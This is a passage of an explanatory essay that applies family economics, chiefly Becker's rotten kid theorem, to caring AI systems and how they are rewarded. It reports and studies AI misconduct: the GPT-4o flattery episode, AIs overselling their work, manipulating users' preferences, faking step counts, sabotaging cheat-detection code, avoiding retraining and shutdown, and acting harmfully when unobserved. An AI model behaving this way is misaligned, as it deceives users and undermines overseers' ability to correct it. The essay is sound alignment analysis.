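Another remedy is to make lying directly lower the liar's payoff. Suppose the AI learns Ann's wishes by watching how she divides her own working time, and a misleading division lowers her payoff by 3. The lie also raises her payoff by 2 for each project the AI does, so she is honest if it will do one project and lies if it will do two. In a follow-up paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) prove a similar result, that people reveal their preferences straightforwardly if they obtain a large enough share of the rewards through their own work.

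This gives a caring AI a second reason not to do everything for people. As it takes over more of the work, people give up less for what they choose, so it can learn less from their choices about what they want.

### Helping everyone or only those who cooperate

A caring AI could also refuse to help people who take advantage of others. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) uses simulated populations to compare this policy with helping everyone. People meet in pairs, and each can give up some payoff, *c*, to give the other a benefit, *b*. A *Samaritan* AI always helps, while a *Discriminatory* AI helps only people who help others, and it can always tell who they are.

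From time to time, a person compares her payoff with another player's and may copy that player's behaviour. The chance that she does is

1/(1 + e^(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

People copy almost at random when β is small, and nearly always copy whoever is doing better when it is large. Booker and colleagues call the first kind of society slow-moving and the second fast-moving.

For 100 people and 30 AIs, with help that lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5, their equations imply that the population cooperates for the following shares of time in the long run.

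| | Samaritan AIs | Discriminatory AIs |
|---|---|---|
| People copy almost at random (β = 0.1) | nearly 100% | 77% |
| People mostly copy success (β = 1) | nearly 0% | nearly 100% |

Samaritan AIs add 30 reliable helpers whom people might imitate, but they also reward selfish people, who receive their help and give nothing back. Discriminatory AIs treat each person as she treats others, so they set no example, but they make it in her interest to help if there are enough of them. With 100 people, more than 26 are needed if help gives the recipient five times what the helper gives up, and more than 101 if it gives only twice as much.

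*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a game where one player proposes a split and the other can reject it. When people strongly imitate success, Samaritan AI proposers have no effect on fairness, while Discriminatory ones lead both groups of people to insist on fair offers.

These are models of imitation, and nobody has tested them on real populations. Booker and colleagues' main results assume that people copy an AI as readily as a person and that the AI never misjudges anyone. A Discriminatory AI that misjudged people would punish some who had done nothing wrong. Becker's parent avoids this problem because she doesn't need to know who did what.

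### When an AI should limit its help

A limit on help is worth having when unlimited help would change what people do in a way that leaves someone worse off. The woman deciding whether to learn a skill learns it only if she expects less than 10 of help, so an AI that promised to keep its help below 10 would get her to learn. The promise makes sense if providing the full 24 would leave others worse off by more than 14, or if others rely on her having the skill. If the help takes few resources and only she is affected, the limit just makes her worse off.

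An AI might keep a promise to limit its help better than a parent can, since developers could build the limit into it. But a built-in limit is dangerous when circumstances change. A tutor that gives only hints is good for a student with an exam next month, but a nurse who has to give the right dose now needs a direct answer.

The objection is that this is paternalism, and it is strongest when the AI limits its help only for the person's own good. An adult who asks for an answer and gets a hint may feel that the AI is treating her as a child, and she may know better than the AI which skills she wants to keep. In such cases, developers could leave the choice to her. For example, they could let her set the tutor to give only hints until the exam, and make the setting hard to change late at night. This would help people who want to learn but expect to be tempted to ask for answers.

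Letting people choose their own limits on help wouldn't work for those who gain from unlimited help at others' expense, because they would never choose a limit. But limiting the help they get isn't really paternalism. If one user's unwillingness to learn takes computing power from everyone else, or leaves nobody able to check the AI's work, the limit protects other people, who also have a claim on the AI's concern.

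## Checking the measure of human welfare

To weigh one person's welfare against another's, a caring AI has to know how both are doing. Becker assumed that the parent knows what everyone in the family has. Developers don't know this about people in general, so they would have to reward an AI for something they can observe, such as people's income, their exam results or how satisfied they say they are. A *welfare measure* is the observable quantity that stands in for human welfare in an AI's reward or payment.

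Even if the AI wants exactly what developers reward, which we assume for now, the measure can leave out something people need.

### What happens to the things a measure leaves out

Suppose people's welfare depends on two things, *a* and *b*, and equals ln *a* + ln *b*, so an extra unit of either matters more when there is less of it. There are 10 units of resources to divide between the two. Developers can measure *a* but not *b*, so they reward the AI for *a* alone.

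| *a* (the AI's reward) | *b* | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.18 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | about 0 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Going from 9.9 to 9.99 raises the AI's reward by less than 1% and lowers welfare by another 2.3. Welfare falls without limit as *b* approaches zero.

If the AI starts at (2, 8), though, reward and welfare rise together for a while. Developers who ended a trial at (4, 6) might reasonably conclude that they had found a good measure.

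The two quantities could be a person's income and her free time, or the welfare of people who answer surveys and of people who don't. Increasing the weight α wouldn't help, because α multiplies whatever number is used to measure human welfare. If that number is *a*, a larger α only gives the AI more reason to take resources from *b*.

### When the harm has no limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives general conditions under which this happens. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, and the AI's reward depends on only some of them. People always prefer more of each attribute, but resources are limited. The AI keeps changing the world until its reward is as high as possible.

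If this process settles down, every attribute the reward leaves out ends up at its minimum. That isn't always a disaster. For instance, if a law kept *b* from falling below 1, welfare in the example could never drop below 2.20 from a start at (5, 5).

The main theorem says when the AI will push welfare below any level one cares to name. There are two conditions:

- For every level of welfare *u*, the feasible states that are at least as good as *u* form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or worse than *u*.
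- At least one attribute that the reward leaves out can fall far enough.

The first condition fails if one attribute can fully make up for another. If welfare were *a* + *b*, each unit taken from *b* would be replaced by a unit of *a*, so rewarding *a* alone would do no harm. The condition tends to hold when attributes have diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the welfare that a little more of it adds, divided by the resources it uses up. In the example, the sensitivities are 1/*a* and 1/*b*. At (9, 1), a unit of *b* is worth nine times as much as a unit of *a*, but the AI's reward depends only on *a*.

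They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, but they reward only two of the four. Whichever two they reward, the system improves things at first but eventually makes them worse than they were before.

The theorem describes where the AI ends up, but not how soon it gets there. A weak AI might never get past the point where *a* and *b* are equal, so the same measure can be useful with a weak AI and dangerous with a more capable one.

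### Three ways to avoid that result

One remedy is to make the AI leave everything outside its reward unchanged. Suppose resources grow from 10 to 12 and the AI has to keep *b* at 5. It raises *a* to 7, and welfare rises to 3.56. An even split would have given 3.58, so people gain slightly less than they could have but aren't harmed. This remedy is difficult to apply because the AI has to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed.

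Another option is to change the reward often. At (2, 8), *a* has the higher sensitivity, so people reward *a*. At (5, 5), the sensitivities are equal, so they switch the AI off. How well this works depends on how much the AI can do between reviews. Welfare falls by only 0.04 if the AI can move 1 unit past the best point before the next review, but almost all of the 3.22 is lost if it can move 4.9 units.

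Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that frequent updates can guarantee an improvement, but they have to assume that the AI doesn't waste resources. An AI that would destroy a lot of *b* for a tiny gain in *a* is best switched off at once. The AI must also let people change its reward, which is the problem that the off-switch game models.

If people can both update the reward and hold everything else fixed at each step, the process leads to the best outcome. This requires the assumptions of both remedies, so it is the hardest to put into practice.

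### Rewarding the means instead of the end

A measure can also go wrong by including too much. Exam results and daily steps are valuable mostly for the benefits they lead to, and an AI that treats them as valuable in themselves may never produce those benefits.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she likes vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for healthier ice cream if she doesn't.

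They use a very small model to show how much damage this confusion can do. The following numbers fit its structure. An AI starts in an ordinary state and takes 98 steps on average to reach a stepping stone, where it spends one step and people lose 1. The next step takes it to the goal, where people gain 101, and then it starts again. A full cycle takes 100 steps and brings people a net gain of 100, or an average of 1 per step.

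Now suppose the reward function gives the AI 2 for each step it spends on the stepping stone, because people are glad to see it there. Going on to the goal would earn it 103 per cycle, or only 1.03 per step, so it stays on the stepping stone. People then lose 1 per step forever, the worst possible outcome in this model, even though the mistaken reward is only about 2% of the reward for the goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again.

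Common ways of learning rewards from people's choices tend to produce this error. When people compare two short clips of an AI at work, they prefer the one that seems likely to lead to a good outcome. The standard method assumes they judge only what happens in the clip. With enough comparisons of single steps, it learns the long-run value of each state and treats that as the reward.

This has happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that teaches people with obsessive-compulsive disorder to resist their compulsions for longer and longer periods. If the AI earns reward each time a patient resists for a minute, and patients leave once cured, it earns the most reward by asking for one minute again and again.

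The theorem covers only the small model, but it suggests two warning signs: the outcome people really want can't happen often, and a step towards it can. Marklund and colleagues cite a partial remedy, a 1999 method by Ng, Harada and Russell for rewarding progress without changing which behaviour is best. Roughly, the AI gets a bonus for moving closer to the goal and loses it for moving away, so standing still gets nothing. Designers have to know which states are closer to the goal, but not exactly how much closer.

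### Making people easier to please

An AI whose reward depends on people's satisfaction can gain by making them easier to please, much as the AI in an earlier example gained by altering itself in the same way.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them and would rate the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further one at +100. Leaving him alone scores 0, showing him three scores 100 in total, and showing him ten scores 800, so a system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him.

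The system would gain nothing by converting him over only two rounds, so making it ignore the distant future could remove this incentive, but doing so can also encourage other kinds of influence. For example, clickbait raises engagement at first but later makes users trust the recommendations less, and only a system that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgment the AI should maximize.

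| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI converts Bob |
| The person's at the end | The AI can ignore everything he wanted earlier |
| The person's at the start | He can't change his mind |
| The judgment he would have had without the AI | The AI can't help him develop better values |
| His at each moment, if the AI leaves his development unchanged | The AI may do almost nothing |
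| His right now, ignoring the future | The AI shows him clickbait |
| That of one version of him that designers think is right | Designers have to choose the version |
| That of every version of him, each of which must do at least as well as without the AI | Often the AI can't do anything |

An AI can still change a person even when his welfare is measured by the wishes he had at the start. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that maximizes the satisfaction of his initial wishes pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

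These toy examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. An AI also shouldn't avoid all influence on people, since they go to teachers and therapists partly to change. Carroll and colleagues point out that people help each other acceptably without having settled these questions. An AI might too, but people who help a friend aren't usually maximizing the friend's ratings.

### The flattering chatbot

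On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users complained that it had begun to flatter them, and the company withdrew the update.

According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Several changes had each looked beneficial, but together they may have made the model more flattering. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

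Changing the weights on the reward signals can make a flattering answer beat an honest one, even if every signal is useful. Suppose the honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, and the flattering one scores 6 and 9. If ratings count for 20% of the reward, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they count for 40%, the flattering one wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but users who tried it in a comparison with the old version liked it, so OpenAI released it. Such comparisons rely partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the update had added to the reward, so a model that had learned to win those ratings was bound to do well.

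OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This probably helps with flattery that users soon tire of. But as Bob's case shows, rewarding long-term satisfaction also gives a model more incentive to change what satisfies people.

Flattery is only one way of looking good to whoever assigns the reward. Redwood Research's April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that AIs oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. This happens mostly on larger and more difficult tasks, where a grader is probably most likely to miss a shortcut.

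### Whose welfare the measure counts

When raters disagree, the measure also has to combine their judgments. Developers often pool the ratings without keeping track of who gave them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that, on average, a model trained this way affects everyone's welfare as if it picked a rater at random for each question and gave the answer that rater would have chosen. The result assumes that people's preferences are weighted sums of a fixed list of features, and that the model gets the same mix of questions in use as in training.

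Suppose 90 raters each gain 1 from answer A rather than answer B, and 10 raters each lose 20. Answer A leaves the group 110 worse off in total, but the model gives it about 90% of the time, because the ratings show which answer people prefer but contain little information about how much they gain or lose.

A measure that counted how strongly people feel would choose B, but it would also reward exaggeration, as when Ann overstated how much she wanted her project. If raters always pick the answer they prefer, following the choice of one rater picked at random gives nobody a reason to lie. In the worst case, this rule achieves almost none of the possible welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues found a much smaller loss in four sets of real preferences, which covered allocating kidneys, distributing donated food, moral dilemmas involving vehicles, and chatbot answers.

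The averages still didn't show that some people lost out. Among 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, some would have been worse off with a model trained on the pooled ratings than with one that picked between answers at random. Maximizing total welfare also harmed some of them.

Developers can prevent this by setting a floor below which nobody's welfare may fall. Suppose the floor is what each person would get from a coin toss. With only the one question above, the model would have to toss a coin, since always giving either answer would leave somebody below the floor. Always giving answer B would have left 90 people half a unit worse off than the coin toss and 10 people 10 units better off, so total welfare is 55 units lower with the floor. Over many questions, someone who loses on one can gain on another, so floors reduce total welfare by less. In the chatbot data, the loss from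 the floors came from a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with most other people's.

A floor protects only people whose preferences developers have collected. A child whose parents use a chatbot, or someone a user is writing about, may never rate an answer. In the notation of the first example, their welfare is part of *b*.

### Rewards from heart rates and exam results

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI should rely less on human ratings. Both are pioneers of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a reward. They object that raters usually judge an AI's advice before anyone has seen its results, so the AI can't discover good ideas that the raters don't appreciate. They would instead reward the AI for measured results. A health assistant's reward could depend on a user's resting heart rate,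 sleep and activity, and a language tutor's on exam results.

Such results have a clear advantage over thumbs-up ratings, because telling someone that she is wonderfully fit doesn't lower her heart rate.

Silver and Sutton know that a single measure isn't enough for an AI that people want to direct towards many different goals. They suggest a reward function that is itself a neural network. When a user asks to get fitter, the network selects relevant signals and combines them into a reward. The user then says how satisfied she is, and her feedback adjusts how the network combines the signals. The AI has many signals to learn from, and a small amount of feedback keeps the reward in line with what she wants.

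They hope this would correct mistakes before they became serious. If an AI were making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it had used up the Earth's resources. They accept that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and that people would have fewer chances to intervene if AIs acted on their own for long periods.

Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning reinforcement learning agents, replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He lists ways an AI could raise its reward without doing what the user meant. It could attach her step counter to a paint shaker, or drug her so that she sleeps longer. If she wants to learn Spanish, it could bribe the examiner. A powerful enough AI could force her to exercise and stop her from switching it off.

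He thinks adjusting the reward through feedback doesn't remove the problem, because the AI can also gain by forcing or manipulating the user into giving good feedback. If every available combination of signals rewards something dangerous, no method of choosing among them will find a safe one.

Byrnes's more extreme cases require an AI that can overpower people, but cheating like the paint shaker doesn't, and it is likely to appear much earlier. When it does, developers can usually notice it, change the reward and try again. Byrnes agrees that this works for now, but he expects it to stop working once an AI can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding what it is doing.

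Silver and Sutton propose updating the measure often. Going by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, this protects people if the AI changes the world slowly enough for them to react and doesn't interfere with the updates. It worked when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, because the model couldn't hide its flattery or prevent the company from replacing it. The proposal is reasonable for AIs in that position, but it doesn't include a way to keep more capable AIs there.

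### What the AI learns to want

So far, we have assumed that the AI wants whatever developers reward. Training doesn't ensure this, even with a perfect measure. Suppose developers reward ln *a* + ln *b* itself, but in training every action that raises *a* also raises *b* by the same amount. An AI that wants only *a* will earn as much reward as one that wants both. The two AIs will behave differently only after release, when they first have to choose between raising *a* and raising *b*.

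Byrnes gives a human example. People avoid addictive drugs even though taking them would produce a strong reward in the brain, because they care about other things and don't want that to change. An AI that plans ahead might avoid retraining for the same reason.

How developers present a task can change what a model learns from the same reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated,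 but the other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%.

A measure that is easy to cheat can therefore cause harm well outside the task it was meant for. The result also shows why developers can't infer an AI's payoff from its reward, since both versions of the model earned reward by cheating but developed different dispositions.

### Testing a measure before relying on it

Suppose a company wants to reward a health assistant for its users' steps, sleep and resting heart rate. A reviewer could begin by listing what this measure leaves out, such as time with friends, money and the enjoyment of food, and asking how much the assistant could reduce each one. An assistant that can only send messages probably couldn't reduce them much, but the same measure may be unsafe for one that controls the user's calendar and bank account.

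Next, she could compare the easiest way to raise the measure with the easiest way to help. Walking five thousand steps takes most people most of an hour, while a machine could fake them much faster. The company should pay people to look for such tricks before it trains the assistant, because the assistant may discover them during training.

She should also work out what the assistant earns after it succeeds. If users cancel their subscriptions once they are fit, it earns more from users who stay close to getting fit but never get there. The company could fix this by crediting the assistant with the reward it would have earned if the users who cancelled had stayed.

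A trial can show whether the measure rises and falls with welfare. The company could give the assistant to 1,000 people chosen at random from 2,000 volunteers, then compare the two groups on an outcome it doesn't use in training or in deciding whether to launch, such as how far people can walk in six minutes. It should ask all the volunteers beforehand what they hope to get from the assistant, since using it may change their answers. The average result can hide harm to some users. If 900 people gain 3 and 100 lose 7, the average gain is 2, and the reviewer needs to find out who the 100 are. She should also check the effects on people who live with the users but never wear a tracker themselves.

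The trial should cover several levels of effort by the assistant, not just the lowest and highest. In the first example, welfare is 3.18 at both (4, 6) and (6, 4). A trial of only those two points would show that the measure had risen by half and welfare hadn't changed, but not that welfare had peaked in between and was falling at (6, 4).

Finally, the reviewer can test what the assistant has learned to want by creating situations where the measure and the user's welfare conflict. For example, a user with a fever might ask whether she should still try to reach 10,000 steps. An assistant that cares about her health will tell her to rest, but so will one that has merely seen similar questions in training. The reviewer should therefore add a different kind of test, such as asking the assistant to repair the software that counts the steps. If the assistant tells the sick user to rest but makes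 the software overcount, its advice is weak evidence that it cares about her health.

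## Testing the predictions on families and on AI systems

Becker's theorem follows logically from its assumptions, so experiments can only test whether real families or AI agents are enough like the household in the proof to behave as it predicts. Economists have tested families, with mostly discouraging results. In the closest studies of AI, language models play simple games with money or tokens, usually with no one adjusting the payments afterwards.

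### Families in the laboratory

Peters, Ünür and colleagues (2004), in *Free-Riding and the Provision of Public Goods in the Family*, had parents and children play a *public good game*. Each player gets some money and divides it between a private account and a group account. Money in the group account grows, but the whole group shares it, so a selfish player who expects no later transfers contributes nothing. Participants played both with relatives and with strangers.

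Molina, Ferrer and colleagues (2018), in *Intergenerational cooperation within the household*, used a version with simple numbers that illustrate what the theorem predicts. Three players start with 10 units each. The experimenters multiply whatever the players contribute to the pot by 1.5 and split it equally among all three. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 15. If a child keeps his 10 while the other two contribute theirs, he ends with 20 and they end with 10 each.

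A selfish child would keep his money among strangers, but in a family his parent can redistribute it at home. If he keeps his 10, the family's total falls from 45 to 40, and if she divides that equally, he gets 13.3 instead of 15. Even a completely selfish child should therefore put in all 10.

Peters and colleagues found that parents and children both contributed more with relatives than with strangers, as one would expect if they cared about each other. But the children didn't contribute enough to maximize the family's income. *Children's Altruism*, which discusses a 1997 version of the study, adds that the children gave less than their parents and that their contributions generally fell as they repeated the game. If the children had been slow to see Becker's point, practice should have raised their contributions. Perhaps they learned instead that no one in the family would even out the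 earnings at home.

The main objection to this test is that the theorem depends on what the parent does after the game. She may not bother to adjust her child's pocket money over a few dollars, or may not know how much he took home. In the three-player example, the child gains by keeping his money unless the parent closes at least three-quarters of the gap between what each person earned and an equal share. So the children's behaviour shows that at least one of Becker's conditions failed, but not which one.

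Molina and colleagues recruited 55 families in Zaragoza, Spain, each with a young person aged 17 to 19, a parent and a grandparent. Everyone played ten rounds with their own family, ten with strangers from the same three generations, and ten in randomly chosen groups. All three generations gave more when playing with relatives. In the other groups, the young people gave less than their elders, but within families the generations gave similar amounts.

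A selfish teenager who expects his parents to even things out would behave this way, but so would one who is fond of them. Molina and colleagues could not tell the two apart because they did not vary whether parents could redistribute the money afterwards. The stakes were also small, with most players earning 8 to 12 euros, including 5 for turning up.

Household experiments more generally give little support to the idea that families use their resources efficiently. Munro's survey of this research, *Intra-Household Experiments* (2018), lists inefficient decisions among the recurring results. There are exceptions. Molina and colleagues cite a study in Burkina Faso that rejected efficiency for polygamous households but not for monogamous ones.

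### Whether parents make up for a lost dollar

Economists can also look at what parents give. Suppose 1 unit of income moves from the child to the parent in the 80/20 family, so that she earns 81 and he earns 19. She still wants each of them to have 50, so her gift should rise from 30 to 31. Any altruistic parent who is already giving should also give 1 more, however generous she is, because the family's total income hasn't changed and neither has the way she wants to divide it.

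*Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers* (Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff, 1997) tested this prediction with the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running US survey that covers parents and their adult children. In 1988, respondents reported whether their parents had given them loans, gifts or support worth $100 or more in the previous year, and how much. Among parents who were giving, shifting a dollar of income from the child to the parents raised the gift by less than 13 cents. The estimate accounted for differences in how altruistic parents were.

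It combines a rise in the gift of about 5 cents for each extra dollar the parents had with a fall of about 8 cents for each extra dollar the child had. If parents responded this weakly to everything, the theorem would be of little practical use. The child who gains 10 by an action that costs his parent 15 would lose only 1.55 in gifts instead of 12.5, and end up 8.45 ahead.

McGarry (2000), in *Testing Parental Altruism*, objects that parents use a child's current income to predict the child's future income. A bad year may signal more bad years to come, so a parent may hold some money back for later.

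Suppose a parent has $200 now and nothing next year, while her child earns $50 in each year. She wants both of them to consume the same amount in both years, $75 each, so she gives him $25 now. If $10 of his current income moves to her and she still expects him to earn $50 next year, she gives him $35, which makes up for the whole loss. If, after the same shift, she expects him to earn only $40 next year, their total income over the two years falls to $290. Each can then consume $72.50 a year, so she gives him $32.50 now. Her gift has risen by only 75 cents for each dollar shifted, although she is as altruistic as before.

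McGarry proves that this kind of learning can make the response any amount between zero and a full dollar, and that in a standard case the response shrinks as current income becomes a better guide to future income. Altonji and colleagues had tried to hold long-run income constant, but McGarry replies that a change in current income also changes what parents expect future income to be. In survey data, a child's past income helped predict gifts even after controlling for current income, which fits this explanation.

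Learning may not explain the whole shortfall, though. If the example ran for many years instead of two, the response would fall towards 50 cents, which is still far above 13.

Villanueva (2002), in *Parental Altruism under Imperfect Information*, offers another explanation. Parents can see roughly what a grown child earns but not whether he could have earned more by working harder. If they made up for every lost dollar, he would have little reason to work. Parents who anticipate this will adjust their gifts only slightly when his income changes, even if they care about him a great deal.

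If this explanation is right, parents should respond more to the earnings of whichever spouse is less likely to cut back on work when the couple receives help. Villanueva tested this on 2,022 married households, assuming that spouse was the husband, and found partial support. A $10,000 fall in the husband's earnings raised the chance of a gift by about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the wife's. But under one method of estimating the size of gifts, which used only couples who received one, parents responded more to the wife's earnings.

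The two explanations have opposite implications for the rotten kid theorem. If McGarry is right, a parent would still respond fully to a single theft, because she learns nothing from it about her child's future earnings. If Villanueva is right, she has deliberately weakened her response to protect his incentive to work. This avoids the Samaritan's dilemma but gives up the discipline that Becker relied on, so a child who takes from her keeps most of what he takes.

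Parents might be paying their children for visits, help or attention rather than giving out of altruism. The one-dollar test was supposed to distinguish these motives, but McGarry's objection leaves economists without a clear way to do so.

### How often parents give

The theorem also requires the parent to give something after every action the child might take. McGarry (2016), in *Dynamic aspects of family transfers*, followed 10,064 adult children of older Americans through nine rounds of a survey over 17 years. About 14% received money from their parents in a typical round. About 46% received money in at least one round, but fewer than 1% received it in all nine.

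Most of these adult children therefore had no gift to lose at any given time. They might still have behaved well for the sake of gifts they expected later, since parents often gave after a child lost a job or got divorced. McGarry found that a temporary fall in income made a gift more likely, so these parents acted somewhat like the parents in Becker's model.

A child could also fear losing his inheritance. *The Marginal Propensity to Spend on Adult Children* (Altonji and Villanueva, 2003) estimates that for each extra dollar parents have over their lifetimes, they give their adult children about 2 cents and leave them another 2 or 3 cents when they die. It also cites research showing that American parents typically divide their estates equally and respond little to differences in their children's incomes. Parents who divide their estates equally could change each child's share in response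 to what the child does, but they don't.

Parents appear to spend about five times as much of an extra dollar on raising and educating their children as on later gifts and bequests. This spending is generous, but it comes early and parents can't take it back.

### A simulation with biased agents

*Reevaluating the Rotten Kid Theorem* (Da Silva, 2024) returns to the example of the wife who could have her husband's night-light disconnected. Da Silva simulated the couple with various cognitive biases over 1,000 iterations, and also used online AI tools. The husband's contributions fell on average, and the effects on the couple's welfare were unpredictable.

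The simulation establishes very little about families. Running it 1,000 times reduces the role of chance, but it can't correct a mistaken assumption about which biases people have or how strong they are. The theorem's proof assumes that people foresee the consequences of their actions, so it is unsurprising that the theorem fails for people who don't. In the 80/20 family, the child goes ahead with the harmful action if he takes account of less than 80% of the gifts he would lose. Finding out how often real people are that short-sighted would be more useful, but that requires observing them.

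### Language models in economic games

Johnson and Obradovich made an early attempt to test AI in this way in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism* (2023). They used a *dictator game*, in which one player decides how much of a sum to share and the other has no say. The most capable of four OpenAI models typically shared about 22% with the human experimenter and about a third with another AI.

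The models are long obsolete, but later experiments should keep one check from the study. Before testing whether a model would share, the researchers tested whether it would take as many tokens as it could when nobody else was affected. The most capable model did so 92% of the time, and the others less than 20%. If a model doesn't try to get tokens for itself, giving them away isn't evidence of altruism. Even the 92% result doesn't show that the model wanted the tokens, which paid for use of OpenAI's services. It may only have recognized which answer was expected.

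Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained models to have particular preferences. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o cooperated more than people usually do and responded little to changes in the payoffs, while the reasoning model o3-mini acted more like a selfish player. Fine-tuning on small sets of artificial examples moved models towards acting either like an agent that cares only about its own payoff or like one that also considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does.

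That second pattern can look exactly like concern for others. In the three-player game, a player who puts a unit in the pot loses half a unit and gives half a unit to each of the other two. An altruist contributes if it gives each of their payoffs at least half the weight it gives its own. Another agent might give the others' payoffs no weight, but take a weighted average of what it would get by contributing alone and what it would get if everyone contributed. It contributes if at least half the weight is on everyone contributing, so nobody could tell the two agents apart by watching them play.

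The two agents might behave very differently towards someone outside the game. Suppose a bystander loses 2 units for each unit put in the pot. An altruist that weights everyone else's payoff at 0.6 times its own would stop contributing. The other agent, which puts a weight of 0.6 on everyone contributing, would carry on because its calculation doesn't include the bystander's loss. An AI like the second agent could cooperate perfectly with the people in a test and ignore everyone else.

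Other experiments build in a concern for others instead of testing for one. Willis and colleagues chose how much of each apple-harvesting agent's reward came from other agents, and Booker and colleagues programmed their simulated AIs to help. These experiments show how a given disposition affects a group, but not whether training has produced that disposition in a language model.

### A test of the theorem on an AI agent

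A more direct test would put an AI agent in the position of Becker's child. The agent starts with 20 units and a volunteer with 80. The agent can take an action that gains it 10 units and costs the volunteer 15. An overseer then splits their combined units equally, but it can only move units from the volunteer to the agent. The overseer should be a simple program, so that the agent can't persuade it to change the split, and the volunteer's units should be worth real money.

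The theorem makes predictions only for an agent that wants the units, so the researchers need to know what the agent is trying to increase. They could instruct it to end with as many units as possible, and first check that it does so when nobody else is affected. Running the same test without that instruction would then show how the agent behaves by default.

The table gives the theory's prediction for each variation. All of them except the two with a tool use the harmful action described above.

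| Situation | Agent ends with if it refrains | If it acts | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer divides last | 50 | 47.5 | Refrains |
| Overseer gives 30 first | 50 | 60 | Acts |
| Agent starts with 35, volunteer with 65 | 50 | 47.5 | Refrains |
| Agent starts with 60, volunteer with 40 | 60 | 70 | Acts |
| Tool adds a fixed 19.5 to the agent's payoff | 50 | 48.75 | Refrains |
| Tool multiplies the agent's payoff per unit by 1.5 | 50 | 58.5 | Acts |
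| Overseer sees everything the agent has | 50 | 47.5 | Refrains |
| Overseer can't see the 10 the agent gains | 50 | 52.5 | Acts |

The gift is 30 in both cases if the agent refrains from the harmful action, so the cases differ only in who acts last. If the agent took the harmful action equally often in both, the prediction would be wrong. An agent that always takes it probably isn't looking ahead to the division. One that never takes it either isn't selfish or isn't convinced that the game is what it seems.

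**Whether there is a transfer.** An agent that starts with 60 gets no gift, so it has nothing to lose. As in the earlier example with the same 100 units, the agent's behaviour should change at a starting income of 40. Researchers should test several starting incomes on each side of 40, including 45, where the agent would still get a gift of 5 if it refrained. A switch at 50, where gifts stop, would count against the theory because it would suggest that the agent responds to whether it receives a gift rather than to how much it would lose.

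**Whether the agent can change how much each unit is worth to it.** The overseer starts with all 100 units and divides them to maximize the product of the two payoffs. The agent can first buy a tool that uses up 22 units. One tool adds a fixed amount to the agent's payoff, and the other multiplies the value of each unit the agent receives. Either would add 19.5 to the payoff of an agent that received 39 units. With the fixed addition, however, the overseer gives the agent fewer units, which cancels most of the benefit. With the multiplier, the agent still gets half the remaining units. A selfish agent should therefore buy only the multiplier. The prediction is wrong if the agent buys both tools equally often or buys neither.

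The researchers could combine this variation with the order of moves to test Dijkstra's condition for an altruist who goes first. Suppose the overseer gives each side 50 units at the start. If the agent has to pay for the multiplier, it would have 28 units left, worth 42, so it should no longer buy the multiplier. If the volunteer has to pay instead, the agent keeps all 50 units, worth 75, and should buy it.

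**Whether the agent knows it is observed.** Being observed matters to a selfish agent only if it changes the division. The agent should take the harmful action if the overseer can't see the extra 10, and refrain if the overseer can. If the researchers don't tell the agent which is true, an agent that doesn't mind risk should take the harmful action whenever it thinks the chance of discovery is below 50%. The prediction would be refuted if agents behaved the same way in the two stated conditions.

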